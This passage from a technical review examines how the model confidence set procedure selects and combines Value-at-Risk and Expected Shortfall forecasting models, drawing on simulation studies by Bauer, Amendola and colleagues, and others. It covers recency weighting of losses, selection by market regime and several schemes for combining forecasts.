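| 1%, joint | 49.9 / 3.0 | 67.4 / 3.6 | 79.7 / 4.0 | 89.8 / 4.2 | 96.2 / 4.1 | 98.0 / 3.1 |
| 2.5%, quantile | 94.3 / 3.5 | 97.3 / 3.7 | 97.6 / 3.7 | 97.7 / 3.5 | 98.1 / 3.4 | 98.7 / 3.2 |
| 2.5%, joint | 66.0 / 3.4 | 79.0 / 3.7 | 87.0 / 3.9 | 93.8 / 3.9 | 97.5 / 3.5 | 98.2 / 2.6 |
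| 5%, quantile | 95.6 / 3.5 | 97.0 / 3.5 | 97.5 / 3.3 | 97.4 / 3.0 | 97.7 / 2.6 | 98.7 / 2.1 |
| 5%, joint | 95.8 / 3.6 | 97.9 / 3.7 | 98.4 / 3.5 | 98.4 / 3.0 | 97.8 / 2.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
| 10%, quantile | 94.3 / 3.4 | 94.7 / 3.2 | 94.8 / 2.8 | 94.7 / 2.3 | 96.2 / 1.9 | 98.7 / 1.5 |
| 10%, joint | 95.5 / 3.5 | 96.8 / 3.4 | 97.3 / 3.1 | 96.6 / 2.5 | 97.0 / 2.0 | 98.7 / 1.5 |

At τ = 2.5%, with the joint loss and 1,000 days, the procedure almost always keeps the correct model but removes only one or two of the other four. Even with ten years of data, 2.6 models remain on average. The test has much better power at τ = 10%, but banks do not report risk at that level.

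At τ = 1%, the procedure removes more models with 63 days of data than with 500, which should not happen if the removals reflect real differences between models. The reason is that, with 63 days, the procedure discards the correct model in half of the samples, twice as often as α = 0.25 would suggest. Potency, the share of samples in which the procedure keeps the correct model, reaches 75% with the joint loss only when there are at least 251 days of data at τ = 1% and 126 days at τ = 2.5%.

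This pattern also holds with thinner tails. With 12 degrees of freedom, the joint loss and 1,000 days, 3.6 models remain at τ = 1% and 3.3 at τ = 2.5%, slightly fewer than in the table. At τ = 5%, the number is 3.0, more than the 2.4 in the table.

### The correct model goes before the optimistic ones

Bauer also recorded how often the procedure removes each model. The next table shows the percentages for VaR forecasts at τ = 1%, scored with the quantile loss.

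| Model | 63 days | 126 | 251 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGARCH-t (correct) | 49 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| GARCH-t | 49 | 29 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| TGARCH-n | 7.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 11 |
| GARCH-n | 26 | 15 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 21 |
| Constant variance | 67 | 60 | 59 | 70 | 86 | 99 |

TGARCH-n and GARCH-n assume normal tails and therefore understate the risk at this level. With up to four years of data, the procedure removed the correct model more often than either of them. With one year, it removed the correct model ten times as often as TGARCH-n. It kept the correct model more often than both only in the ten-year samples. Even in those samples, it removed GARCH-t more often than TGARCH-n, although GARCH-t has a slightly lower expected loss.

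A different joint loss from the Fissler-Ziegel class, which Bauer calls FZG, gave the same wrong order at τ = 1%. At τ = 2.5%, the procedure removed the correct model least often. With 1,000 days and the FZG loss, it removed the correct model in 3% of samples, GARCH-t and TGARCH-n in 15% each, GARCH-n in 32% and the constant-variance model in 94%.

### Why optimistic models survive

At τ = 2.5%, a sample of 500 days contains 12.5 exceedances on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so one sample may easily have 9 and another 16. At τ = 1%, the expected number is 5 in 500 days and 0.63 in 63 days.

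Each exceedance has a large effect on the mean loss. In the worked example, a return of −3% against a VaR of −2% gave an FZ0 loss of 16. In a sample of 1,000 days, this one day moves the mean loss by 16/1,000 = 0.016, more than the expected gap of 0.010 between GARCH-t and the correct model. Part of this effect cancels when the test subtracts one model's loss from another's, because both models have a high loss on the same day. But the losses of the two forecasts in the example still differed by 9.1 that day, which moves the mean difference by 0.009.

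Having few exceedances would add noise to any comparison. It also works in favour of optimistic models, because a VaR closer to zero scores better on every day without an exceedance. Take the correct model and TGARCH-n, which have the same volatility forecast σ. At τ = 1%, the correct VaR is −2.62σ and the normal VaR is −2.33σ. Under the quantile loss:

- When the return is above −2.33σ, TGARCH-n scores better by 0.01 × 0.295σ, or about 0.003σ.
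- When the return is below −2.62σ, the correct model scores better by 0.99 × 0.295σ, or about 0.29σ.
- When the return is between the two forecasts, the correct model scores better on nearly all such days, by an amount that depends on how far the return fell.

TGARCH-n, the wrong model, has a lower loss than the correct one on the 98.6% of days when the return is not below −2.33σ. In 42% of 63-day samples, no return falls below that level, so TGARCH-n has the lower loss every day.

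Bauer derives that the correct model's expected advantage equals the probability that the return falls between the two forecasts, multiplied by the average distance from such a return up to the optimistic VaR. All other contributions cancel on average. Here the probability is about 0.37%, or roughly one day a year.

The FZ0 loss has the same asymmetry. With σ = 1, TGARCH-n's loss is 0.19 lower than the correct model's on an ordinary day, but 41 higher on a day with a return of −5. One such day therefore offsets TGARCH-n's advantage over about 215 ordinary days.

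When the VaR is too cautious, the asymmetry reverses and the error becomes much easier to detect. This is one reason power improves so much at τ = 5% and 10%, along with the higher number of exceedances. At those levels the normal distribution puts VaR further from zero than the Student t does, so TGARCH-n and GARCH-n are too cautious.

### Variance estimates that are too small

In a sample with no extreme returns, the mean loss difference wrongly favours the optimistic model. Its standard error is also too small, because that model's loss is lower by a similar small amount every day. The block bootstrap only resamples days already in the sample, so it cannot add the missing extreme returns. In Bauer's simulations, the bootstrap variances are strongly skewed, and both their average and most of the individual values are below the true variance.

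Bauer repeated the quantile-loss simulations with the correct variances to see which of the two errors matters more. At τ = 1%, most of the wrong order remained, so it comes mainly from mean differences with the wrong sign. At the higher risk levels, the understated variances caused a considerable share of the removals of GARCH-n. Some of the power in the tables therefore comes from understated standard errors.

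Another check replaced the quantile losses with normally distributed losses with the same means, variances and correlations. The procedure still removed few models, but it kept the best one more often, and it now removed models with higher expected losses more often at every risk level. The low power thus comes partly from small differences between the models, while the wrong order of removal at τ = 1% comes from the shape of the loss distribution.

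### Significant results in the wrong direction

The 2025 version shows the same problem in the simplest case, a Diebold-Mariano test of two models. Bauer compared the correct model with TGARCH-n in 10,000 simulated samples, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and shocks with four degrees of freedom. A type III error is a significant result that favours the wrong model. The next table shows the results for the joint loss at τ = 2.5%.

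| Days | Significant for the correct model | Significant for the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| 500 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 2,500 | 24.2% | 0.2% |

With one year of data, a significant result was about twelve times as likely to favor the worse model as the better one. With four years, significant results usually favored the better model, but they occurred in only 8% of the samples. Bauer cites an earlier simulation study by Deng and Qiu in which a one-sided version of the test seldom favored the worse model, so how often this error occurs may depend on the design.

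In another simulation, a bank deliberately understated its risk by reporting its 2.5% quantile as its 1% VaR. With constant volatility, the test detected this in 5% of the one-year samples, 37% of the four-year samples and 81% of the ten-year samples. When the errors were smaller, the test detected overstated risk more easily than understated risk. Over one year, its power was 14% against a forecaster who reported the 0.5% quantile and 1% against one who reported the 1.5% quantile.

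In the 2025 version, the results labelled as comparing the correct model with GARCH-t look doubtful because they are almost the same as those for TGARCH-n. For VaR at τ = 2.5%, power stays below 1% even with ten years of data. That would make sense for TGARCH-n, because the normal and the Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom have nearly identical 2.5% quantiles, but there is no obvious reason for it with GARCH-t, which has the right tails but the wrong volatility. The tables may repeat the TGARCH-n comparison by mistake.

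### How correlated losses help

The test would have even less power if the models' losses were not so highly correlated. If two losses have the same standard deviation s and a correlation ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of

s·√(2(1 − ρ))

If each model's loss has standard deviation s, the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 1.41s when the losses are independent and 0.14s when their correlation is 0.99. Reducing the noise tenfold helps the test as much as using a hundred times as many days. At τ = 2.5%, the joint losses of the correct model and GARCH-t have a correlation of 0.989 in Bauer's simulations. The constant-variance model's losses have a correlation of only 0.734 with those of the correct model, but its expected loss is so much higher that the procedure usually detects the difference anyway.

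### The choice of loss and test statistic

Bauer recommends scoring VaR and ES together when there are at least two years of data, because the size of the losses beyond VaR helps identify models with thin tails. The pairwise tests support this, but the MCS results support it only partly. At τ = 1% and 2.5%, the quantile loss left fewer models than the joint loss after 500 and 1,000 days, and the joint loss did clearly better only after 2,500 days. At τ = 1%, some of the quantile loss's apparent advantage is spurious, because it also removed the correct model more often.

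The two losses differ most in the short samples at τ = 2.5%, where potency after 63 days is 94% with the quantile loss and 66% with the joint loss. At this level, the correct VaR is −1.84σ and the normal VaR is −1.96σ, so TGARCH-n is slightly too cautious about VaR. But its ES is far too optimistic, at −2.34σ instead of the correct −2.91σ. Only the joint loss depends on ES, so it alone gives TGARCH-n an undeserved advantage on quiet days.

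In the longest samples, with five models and 2,500 days, the asymmetric Laplace loss left fewer models in the confidence set than FZG in all twelve combinations of risk level and tail thickness. Its potency was higher in eleven of them and 0.1 percentage points lower in the other. Both versions of the study report no uniform pattern in the differences between the joint losses, but these results are a modest argument for the asymmetric Laplace loss, and so for FZ0.

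T-R was riskier than T-max in short samples. At τ = 1% and with up to 251 days, it removed the correct model much more often than α = 0.25 allows. T-max had the same problem at 63 and 126 days but kept the correct model in about 80% of the 251-day samples. T-R probably did worse because a single pair with the wrong sign and a very small variance is enough to make it large.

### Ten models instead of five

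Bauer then added two GARCH models with other tail thicknesses and three RiskMetrics models, which forecast volatility with an exponentially weighted average of past squared returns. The cells again show potency in per cent and the number of models left, now out of ten, for the joint loss.

| τ | 63 days | 126 | 251 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.8 / 6.4 | 73.6 / 8.0 | 87.1 / 8.8 | 94.6 / 9.1 | 98.9 / 8.8 | 99.9 / 6.6 |
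| 2.5% | 75.5 / 7.6 | 86.9 / 8.5 | 93.6 / 8.9 | 98.3 / 9.0 | 99.6 / 8.4 | 99.8 / 5.7 |
| 5% | 88.4 / 7.9 | 93.9 / 8.6 | 97.4 / 8.8 | 99.5 / 8.7 | 99.9 / 8.0 | 99.9 / 5.8 |
| 10% | 92.0 / 7.9 | 96.7 / 8.3 | 98.6 / 8.3 | 99.7 / 8.0 | 99.9 / 7.3 | 99.5 / 4.2 |

At τ = 2.5% and 1,000 days, the procedure removed on average 1.6 models out of ten, hardly more than the 1.5 it removed out of five. Adding good models lowers the average loss, which makes a bad model stand out. But adding models also raises the critical value, because the largest of ten t-statistics tends to exceed the largest of five even when all models are equally good. The second effect was stronger here. For VaR forecasts, the procedure removed even the constant-variance model 5 to 10% less often than with five models, and at τ = 1% and 2.5% it removed each of the other inferior models in less than 10% of the samples.

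With the larger universe, the best model also survived more often at every risk level in samples of 500 days or more, but less often in some shorter samples. At τ = 5% and 63 days, for example, potency fell from 95.8% to 88.4%. The simulations did not cover universes of 32 or 90 models, the sizes used in the studies of forecast combination.

### The criticism from trading strategies

*How hard is it to pick the right model?* (Aparicio and López de Prado, 2018) gives a harsher assessment of the procedure, based on simulated trading strategies instead of tail-risk models. One strategy had a higher expected return than the rest. With 50 or 100 strategies and 250 days of returns, it needed an annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) above 7 to be the only survivor. For comparison, the paper reports a ratio of 0.38 for the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2014 and an average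 typically below 2 for even the best hedge funds.

They also object that the procedure overfits. The strategies it selected had done well in the sample, but did no better than the excluded ones in later data. In a variant with only twelve quarterly observations per strategy, it removed a large share of the strategies even when all were equally good. This contradicts Hansen and colleagues' guarantee, although that guarantee is for large samples.

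Bauer replies that the simulated strategies are independent, while real ones are likely to be correlated and therefore easier to tell apart. Aparicio and López de Prado concede this point. At a correlation of 0.95, the gap in Sharpe ratios that produces a given t-statistic is only 22% of the gap for independent strategies. Forecasts of the same portfolio's VaR are usually at least that strongly correlated, so the required Sharpe ratio of 7 is a poor guide to how well the test separates them.

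Correlation does not resolve the objection about overfitting. Any method that selects models on their past losses will favour those that did well by chance in the sample, and a tail-risk model can do well simply because no crash occurred.

Aparicio and López de Prado also found inconsistent results with T-max, and they cite a correction by Hansen and colleagues as a warning against it. But that correction concerns an accidental combination of the T-max elimination rule with a different test statistic. T-max is coherent when used with its own rule, though it tends to keep many models.

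### Trimming a pool or proving a winner

Bauer concluded in 2024 that the procedure may be suitable for narrowing down a set of models, for instance before averaging their forecasts, but not for testing whether a new model beats its competitors.

The second half of this conclusion is well supported. Suppose a researcher's new model is the correct one, and the researcher wants the test to eliminate every other model. At τ = 2.5%, with 1,000 days of data and the FZG loss, GARCH-t survives in 85% of the samples, so the test fails to single out the correct model at least that often. With ten years of data, it still fails at least 82% of the time.

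Trimming is less demanding. Including GARCH-n, whose excess loss at τ = 2.5% is 0.040, harms a pool much less than including the constant-variance model, whose excess loss is 0.223, and the procedure identifies the constant-variance model in most samples. With four years of data, it also keeps the best model far more often than the required 1 − α. Bauer infers that a high α seems safe in samples of that length.

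The case for trimming is much weaker at τ = 1%. The 2025 version suggests that about one year of data may be enough to trim the worst VaR models, even at low risk levels. But in the one-year samples at τ = 1%, the procedure removed each of the two models with correct tails in 22% of cases, and TGARCH-n in only 2%. It removed the constant-variance model in 59%, which helped, but the remaining pool leaned towards models that understate risk. An average of their forecasts would also understate it.

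The simulations are also easier for the procedure than real markets. One candidate model is exactly right, and the process that generates returns never changes, so a longer sample is always better. Bauer's advice to use several years of data for extreme quantiles is harder to apply when the market changes during those years.

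## The training window and the weight given to recent days

The best length for the MCS training window depends on how quickly the market changes. In *Adaptive combinations of tail-risk forecasts*, the first version of their study, Amendola, Candila and colleagues (2024) used a window of 1,000 days, or about four years. They kept this length in the 2026 revision but changed how often they update the models.

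### The daily routine

In the revision, the researchers repeat four steps every trading day:

1. Estimate all 32 models on the last 1,000 returns and forecast the next day's VaR and ES with each.
2. Compute every model's FZ0 loss on each of the last 1,000 days and run the training MCS on these losses.
3. Combine the next day's forecasts from the models in the SSM.
4. Move both windows forward by one day.

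The first version re-estimated the models and repeated the selection only once every 25 days, 54 times for the S&P 500 and 53 times for the Shanghai Composite. A crash just after an update could not change the pool for almost five weeks. Daily updating removes this delay. Consecutive windows still share 999 of their 1,000 days, so the evidence changes little from day to day unless an exceedance enters or leaves the window.

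Taylor and Wang used 1,800 days to estimate both their models and their combinations. At τ = 2.5%, this raises the expected number of exceedances to 45, from 25 with 1,000 days, but the oldest observations are more than seven years old.

### Fitted values in the first windows

The routine needs 1,000 past forecasts before it can select any models, and each forecast needs 1,000 earlier returns. Using only genuine forecasts would therefore require 2,000 days of data before the first combination. Amendola and colleagues had fewer than 2,400 days for each index, so they filled the first training windows with fitted values, the VaR and ES that a model produces for the same days used to estimate its parameters.

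Fitted values make a model look better than it is, because its parameters were estimated from the same returns it is being tested on. The advantage grows with the number of parameters, since each one can fit some of the noise. It is largest for models whose parameters minimise a tail loss directly, such as the CAViaR family. Historical simulation does not have this advantage, because its forecast for a given day uses only earlier returns.

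A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model estimates one parameter, a constant VaR, by minimising the FZ0 loss over n days, and the correct ES is known. In large samples, its average loss on those days is lower than that of the true VaR by about

(1 − τ) / (2n·|ES|·f)

where f is the density of the returns at the VaR. For Student t returns with three degrees of freedom, τ = 2.5% and n = 1,000, this is 0.005. On later days, the estimated VaR does worse than the true one by the same amount. The fitted values therefore flatter the model by 0.010 in total, which is as large as the expected gap between GARCH-t and the correct model in Bauer's simulations.

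To limit this problem, the revision leaves the first 500 days of combined forecasts, which Amendola and colleagues call a burn-in, out of the evaluation. When the evaluation starts in December 2018, genuine forecasts have replaced half of the fitted values in the training window. The rest drop out over the next 500 days, which is more than half of the 876 test days for the S&P 500. A burn-in of 1,000 days would have removed all the fitted values but left only 376 test days, with about nine expected exceedances.

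The first version had no burn-in, and its algorithm ran the training MCS on the same 1,000 days used for estimation, so fitted values could influence every selection. That is a reason to give the revision more weight where the two versions differ.

### Weighting recent losses more heavily

In the basic method, a loss from four years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Amendola and colleagues also tried a weighted loss that favours recent days:

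Wₜ = (1 − λ)·Wₜ₋₁ + λ·FZ0ₜ

With λ = 0.06, the latest loss has a weight of 6%, the one before it has a weight of 5.64%, and each earlier loss has 6% less weight than the loss that followed it. The first version used the same weights but defined λ as the weight on the old value, so λ was 0.94.

The weights halve about every 11 days. The last 100 days carry 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰ = 99.8% of the total weight (the paper gives 99.70%), so the other 900 days of the window hardly matter. If daily losses are independent, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

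(2 − λ)/λ ≈ 32 days

At τ = 2.5%, this effective sample contains only 0.8 expected exceedances. The revision includes checks with λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.09. The next table compares the three settings.

| λ | Half-life in days | Effective sample in days | Expected exceedances, τ = 2.5% | Expected exceedances, τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 22.8 | 65.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.06 | 11.2 | 32.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
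| 0.09 | 7.3 | 21.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three settings have a very short memory, so the checks cannot show whether a slower decay would work better. An effective sample of 500 days would need λ ≈ 0.004. Amendola and colleagues leave choosing λ from the data to future research.

RiskMetrics uses a decay of 0.94 to forecast daily volatility. The decay suits that purpose because every return contains information about volatility. But a tail loss depends mainly on exceedances, and if the VaR is correct, the chance of having none in 32 days is 44% at τ = 2.5% and 72% at τ = 1%.

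In the worked example from the first section, the first model's loss is 0.22 lower than that of the second, more cautious model on an ordinary day, but 9.1 higher on a day with a return of −3%. If that return follows a long quiet period, the weighted loss ranks the second model first on that day and for the next 15 trading days, after which the first model ranks first again. The ranking therefore depends mostly on whether there was an exceedance in the last three weeks. In calm markets, it favours models that understate risk, which do worst in the next crash.

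### How the weighted loss might enter the test

The paper defines Wₜ but does not state how the weighted series enters the training MCS, or which block length the bootstrap uses. The test may compare the models' latest values of W, which would give recent days the weights described above. Or it may treat Wₜ as the loss on day t and average it over the window, as it would any other loss series. The consequences of averaging follow from the formula, but Amendola and colleagues do not report them.

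Each day's loss enters W with a weight of 0.06 and remains in the later values of W with a shrinking weight. An old loss has had time to contribute its full weight to the average, while the latest has contributed only once. In a window of T days, the loss on day s ends up with a weight proportional to

1 − 0.94^(T−s+1)

| Day | Weight in the latest value of W | Weight in the average of W, relative to an old day |
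|---|---|---|
| Latest | 6.0% | 0.06 |
| 10 days earlier | 3.2% | 0.49 |
| 20 days earlier | 1.7% | 0.73 |
| 50 days earlier | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| 100 days earlier | 0.01% | 1.00 |

Averaging the smoothed series thus gives the latest day the least weight, the reverse of what was intended. But the missing weight adds up to only about 16 days out of 1,000, so the models' average losses would be almost the same as without any weighting.

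The standard errors would change much more. Smoothing makes the series less variable from day to day but strongly autocorrelated, since each value of W consists mostly of the previous one. With short blocks, the bootstrap reflects the lower variability but little of the autocorrelation, so the standard errors are too small and the t-statistics too large. The next table shows by how much, assuming that the original loss differentials are independent from day to day.

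| Block length in days | Standard error, relative to the correct one | Factor by which t-statistics are too large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

At α = 0.25, a test of two equally good models should remove one of them 25% of the time. It would do so about 73% of the time with three-day blocks, and still 56% of the time with ten-day blocks.

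The automatic block length in Bernardi and Catania's R package would not reliably prevent this. The package sets the length by counting the significant coefficients in an autoregression. A smoothed series of independent differentials needs only one coefficient, of 0.94, although its dependence lasts for months. The rule would therefore choose a block of one day, which the 2026 version of the package would raise to three. Some of the 496 pairs of models would show further significant coefficients by chance, so the actual blocks could be longer.

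Amendola and colleagues found that the weighted loss produced "greater sparsity", with far fewer models in the SSM. If the test averaged W with short blocks, understated standard errors could explain much of that result, and many of the removals would be spurious.

The set may also be smaller because the models differ more over a few weeks than over four years, in which case a recency-weighted test should keep fewer of them. But a small set is not evidence of a better selection, because a test that relied on about 32 days would also make many mistakes. Even with 63 days, the procedure discarded the correct model in a third of the samples that Bauer simulated at τ = 2.5%.

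Running the weighted procedure on simulated models with identical expected losses would show how many of the removals are false. Longer blocks would also help, but a 1,000-day window contains only ten separate 100-day blocks, too few to estimate the variance reliably.

The test assumes that the expected loss differentials between models are constant. If they changed fast enough to justify a half-life of 11 days, they would violate this assumption, even if the standard errors were correct.

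### How the set changed over time

In the first version, no model stayed in the SSM in every training window for either index, with or without weighting. Semi-parametric models did best overall. Parametric models performed well only in some periods, and historical simulation did poorly. The researchers also applied six backtests, and no model passed all six in every training window on the Shanghai Composite.

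The use of fitted values probably favoured the semi-parametric models in these comparisons, but it cannot fully explain their results, because the same models also had some of the lowest losses on later data.

As exceedances enter and leave the window, a model near the threshold can drop out of the set and return even if its expected performance stays the same. The changes in membership therefore do not show that the best model changed each time.

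A crisis also affects the two losses for very different lengths of time. The crash of March 2020 entered the equally weighted window within days, was still there when the sample ended in June 2022, and would have dropped out only in 2024, regardless of market conditions. With λ = 0.06, a loss has only about 5% of its original weight after 50 trading days, so the crash had almost no influence on the latest value of W by the summer of 2020. A risk manager who expects another crisis might want to give more weight to the models that did well in the last one, but neither scheme can do this.

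### Selecting models by market regime

Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, group past days by market conditions instead of by age. The user defines a few separate states, such as calm and crisis. The method assigns each past loss to the state visible at the time of the forecast, then runs the usual MCS procedure separately for each state. When a new crisis begins, the risk manager can combine the models that survived on earlier crisis days, however long ago those were.

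Their motivating example has two GARCH models, one with normal shocks and one with Student t shocks. The true shocks are normal in calm periods and fat-tailed in crises, so each model has the wrong distribution part of the time. A regulator reports the current state with some error. If the reports are accurate enough, choosing a model for each reported state gives better forecasts than always using the model with the lower average loss.

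For each state, the procedure has the same large-sample guarantee as the original. The ranking of the models within a state must not change over time, but the size of the differences between them may. This assumption is weaker than the strict stationarity that Hansen and colleagues assume. The estimation windows must have a limited length, which also makes it possible to compare models that are special cases of one another.

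In a simulation, Bauer and Kazak gave ten models the same average performance but reversed their ranking between two equally likely states. The ordinary MCS rarely removed any, as it should when average performance is equal. The conditional version removed more models as the sample grew from 150 to 1,000 days and as the differences between the models increased. The simulated losses were normally distributed, so the experiment avoids the problems that rare exceedances cause.

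Another simulation compared the state-by-state test with a two-step method by Giacomini and White. That method tests all the states jointly and, if the test rejects, picks the model with the lower average loss in the current state. A large difference in one state can make the joint test reject, and the method then chooses a model in the other state on very weak evidence. It removed the better model in the second state in 40% of the 500-day samples when the first state had a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and the second had a small difference in the opposite direction. But the joint test had more power and made few such errors when the differences were large in both states.

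Rare states are a problem for both methods. The state-by-state test detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in 66% of the samples when a state covered half of the 500 days, but in only 33% when it covered a fifth of them. The problem is worse for tail losses, because there are so few of them. If a fifth of a 1,000-day window counts as a crisis, a correct VaR at τ = 2.5% is exceeded on only about five of those crisis days.

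Bauer and Kazak then applied the procedure to ES forecasts for 30 large US stocks. They averaged the forecasts of the models, out of 20, that the procedure retained at α = 0.05. The states were stress periods of the kind the Basel rules require. Each consisted of the 252 days on which a group of risk factors, such as exchange rates or commodity prices, was most severe. The data for selecting the models began in 2000, and the forecasts covered 2015 to 2019.

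The selected models varied between stocks, stress periods and forecast horizons. The procedure excluded models based on extreme value theory for every stock, and it chose historical simulation less often than most other models. Unlike in the simulation, the ordinary MCS kept fewer models than the conditional version, most likely because it could use up to 15 years of losses, while a stress period has only one year. The bootstrap used just 100 resamples, which gives a p-value near 0.05 a simulation error of about 0.02.

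These results show that the choice of models depends on the stress period, but not that the resulting forecasts are better, because Bauer and Kazak report neither losses nor backtests for the combinations. A rival procedure, which often kept the models based on extreme value theory, produced much more negative ES forecasts. Bauer and Kazak conclude that it overstated risk, which is partly why they prefer their own procedure.

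The size of the forecasts, however, suggests that Bauer and Kazak's procedure may have kept the models that understate risk, the same error that Bauer had found in short samples. For Bank of America, the average one-day ES was −1.60 with the ordinary MCS, between −1.60 and −1.64 in the stress periods, and about −3.5 with the rival method. If these figures are percentages and returns are roughly normal, an ES of −1.60% implies a daily standard deviation of 0.68%, while the rival method's forecast implies 1.5%. The higher figure is more plausible because a single bank stock is normally more volatile than the S&P 500, which had a standard deviation of 1.1% in the data that Amendola and colleagues used, though those data include the 2020 crash.

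The published averages also probably contain a mistake. For every stock, they are identical for the 10-day and 20-day groups of risk factors, although the paper describes the two groups' stress periods as quite different.

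## Ways of weighting the forecasts that remain

After the training MCS has chosen the models for a given day, the risk manager has several VaR forecasts and several ES forecasts but needs one of each. The simplest schemes use only the forecasts. Others estimate weights from past losses, so they rely again on the few exceedances that determined the selection.

Below, K is the number of models in the SSM, and VaRᵢ and ESᵢ are model i's forecasts for the next day.

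### Equal weights, medians and trimmed means

The simple average is

VaR = (1/K)·Σ VaRᵢ and ES = (1/K)·Σ ESᵢ

An equally weighted average has no parameters to estimate. The combined ES is always at or below the combined VaR, because each model's ES is at or below its own VaR.

Equal weighting gives more total weight to the types of model with more variants. Of the 32 models that Amendola and colleagues used, 18 are parametric, nine are semi-parametric and five are historical simulations with different windows, so a simple average of all 32 gives the parametric models 56% of the weight. The training MCS does not correct this, because it compares losses without accounting for how many similar models are in the set.

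One extreme forecast can also distort an average. Suppose five models forecast VaRs of −2.0%, −2.1%, −2.2%, −2.3% and −6.0%, the last from a historical simulation whose window still contains a crash. The average is −2.92%, well below four of the five forecasts. The median is −2.2%, and would not change even if the last forecast were −20%.

The median has the opposite weakness. If most of the models understate the tail, the minority that gets it right has almost no influence. The median VaR and the median ES may also come from different models, although the ES still cannot be above the VaR. Taylor and Wang therefore tried another version, which treats each pair of forecasts as a point in a plane and picks the most central point, so that the VaR and ES come from the same model.

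*A Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall of Cryptocurrencies* (Trucíos and Taylor, 2022) also included the maximum and minimum of the forecasts. The forecasts are normally negative, so the minimum is the most cautious choice, and a single overly pessimistic model can determine it.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the average and the median. In the symmetric version, Taylor and Wang drop the N highest and the N lowest forecasts and average the rest, choosing N to minimise the past joint loss. Other versions trim only one side, or trim VaR and ES on opposite sides to narrow or widen the gap between them. The version that narrows the gap drops the highest VaRs and the lowest ESs, and it can produce an ES above the VaR, which is impossible. For example, if one model forecasts a VaR of −2% and an ES of −2.5%, and another forecasts −3% and −4%, trimming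 one forecast of each kind leaves a VaR of −3% and an ES of −2.5%.

Trimming also selects models, but by how extreme their forecasts are today rather than by their past performance. It can therefore discard the only model whose forecast already reflects a jump in volatility.

### When averaging is safe

For a given return, the graph of the quantile loss against the VaR forecast consists of two straight lines that meet at the return, so the loss is convex. For any weights wᵢ that are not negative and sum to one, this means

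QL(Σ wᵢ·VaRᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ·QL(VaRᵢ)

The average forecast never scores worse than the members' average score, on any day and whatever the return.

Averaging two VaR forecasts gives a lower loss than the average of their individual losses only on days when the return falls between them. If the forecasts are −2% and −2.5% at τ = 0.025 and the return is −2.25%, their losses are 0.00244 and 0.00006, which average 0.00125, while the average forecast has a loss of zero. If the return is above both forecasts or below both, the average forecast's loss equals the average of the two losses.

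FZ0 offers less protection. Write x for the depth of the ES forecast, meaning −ES, and D for the true depth. If the VaR forecast is correct, the expected loss is

D/x + log x − 1

and its second derivative with respect to x is (2D − x)/x³. This is positive only if x is less than 2D, so the expected loss is convex only for ES forecasts less than twice as deep as the true ES. Patton and colleagues give the second derivatives at the true pair of VaR and ES. The two own derivatives are positive and the cross derivative is zero, so near the truth the expected loss is convex in both forecasts together.

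Averaging can do harm when the forecasts are far from the true value. Suppose the true ES is −2.5% and two models have the correct VaR but forecast an ES of −6% and −12%. Their expected losses are −3.397 and −2.912, which average −3.154. The average ES forecast of −9% has an expected loss of −3.130, which is slightly worse. Errors this large are unusual, but historical simulation can produce errors nearly as large when a calm period follows a crash.

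A weaker guarantee holds everywhere. Patton and colleagues cite a result by Fissler that the sets of forecasts with the same expected FZ0 loss form convex contours. A weighted average of several forecast pairs therefore never has a higher expected loss than the worst of them, provided that VaR and ES have the same weights. The reason is that a loss of at most c is equivalent to

A ≤ x·(c + 1 − log x)

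where A is the expression from the first section that depends only on the VaR forecast and the return. The left side is convex in VaR and the right side is concave in x, so if two pairs satisfy the inequality, every pair on the line between them does too. The argument also works for the realised loss on a single day.

The two forecasts from the first section's worked example show both effects. On an ordinary day, their losses average −3.781, and the averaged forecast has a slightly worse loss of −3.775. On the day of the −3% return, their losses average 7.55, and the averaged forecast has a loss of 7.13. The improvement on the bad day outweighs the small increases in loss on the 39 ordinary days that go with it.

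These results compare the loss of an average forecast with its members' average loss or the worst member's loss, so they don't show that the average beats its best member. Selection helps by lowering these benchmarks. If five of 32 models have an expected loss 0.2 higher than the others, removing them lowers the members' average loss by 0.031 before any weighting begins.

### Weights proportional to the loss

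The first version of Amendola and colleagues' study included a scheme that gives better models more weight:

wᵢ = Cᵢ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cᵢ is model i's cumulated FZ0 loss over the training window. The scheme has no parameters to estimate. The paper describes the weights as inversely proportional to the loss, but the formula makes them directly proportional. It works as intended only because FZ0 losses are usually negative when returns are in decimals, so the best model has the largest number in absolute terms.

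If two models have mean losses of −3.6 and −3.4, their weights are 3.6/7.0 = 0.514 and 3.4/7.0 = 0.486. Expressing the same returns in per cent raises every loss by log 100, so the means become about 1.005 and 1.205, and the weights become 0.455 and 0.545. The worse model now gets more weight.

Weighting by the reciprocal of the loss would give the model with the lower loss the larger weight when returns are in per cent, but the smaller weight when they are in decimals. If the decimal returns were multiplied by about 33, the mean losses would be −0.1 and 0.1. Their reciprocals would sum to zero, so scaling the weights to sum to one would require dividing by zero.

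Even in decimals, the scheme gives nearly the same weights as a simple average. A gap of 0.2 moves the weights only from 50/50 to 51/49, although it is nearly as large as the gap between the correct model and the constant-variance model in Bauer's simulations at τ = 2.5%.

The 2026 revision dropped this scheme. It uses three others, equal weights and two schemes by Taylor, and applies each to the models selected with the equally weighted loss and, separately, to those selected with the recency-weighted loss, which makes six combinations.

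### Relative score combination

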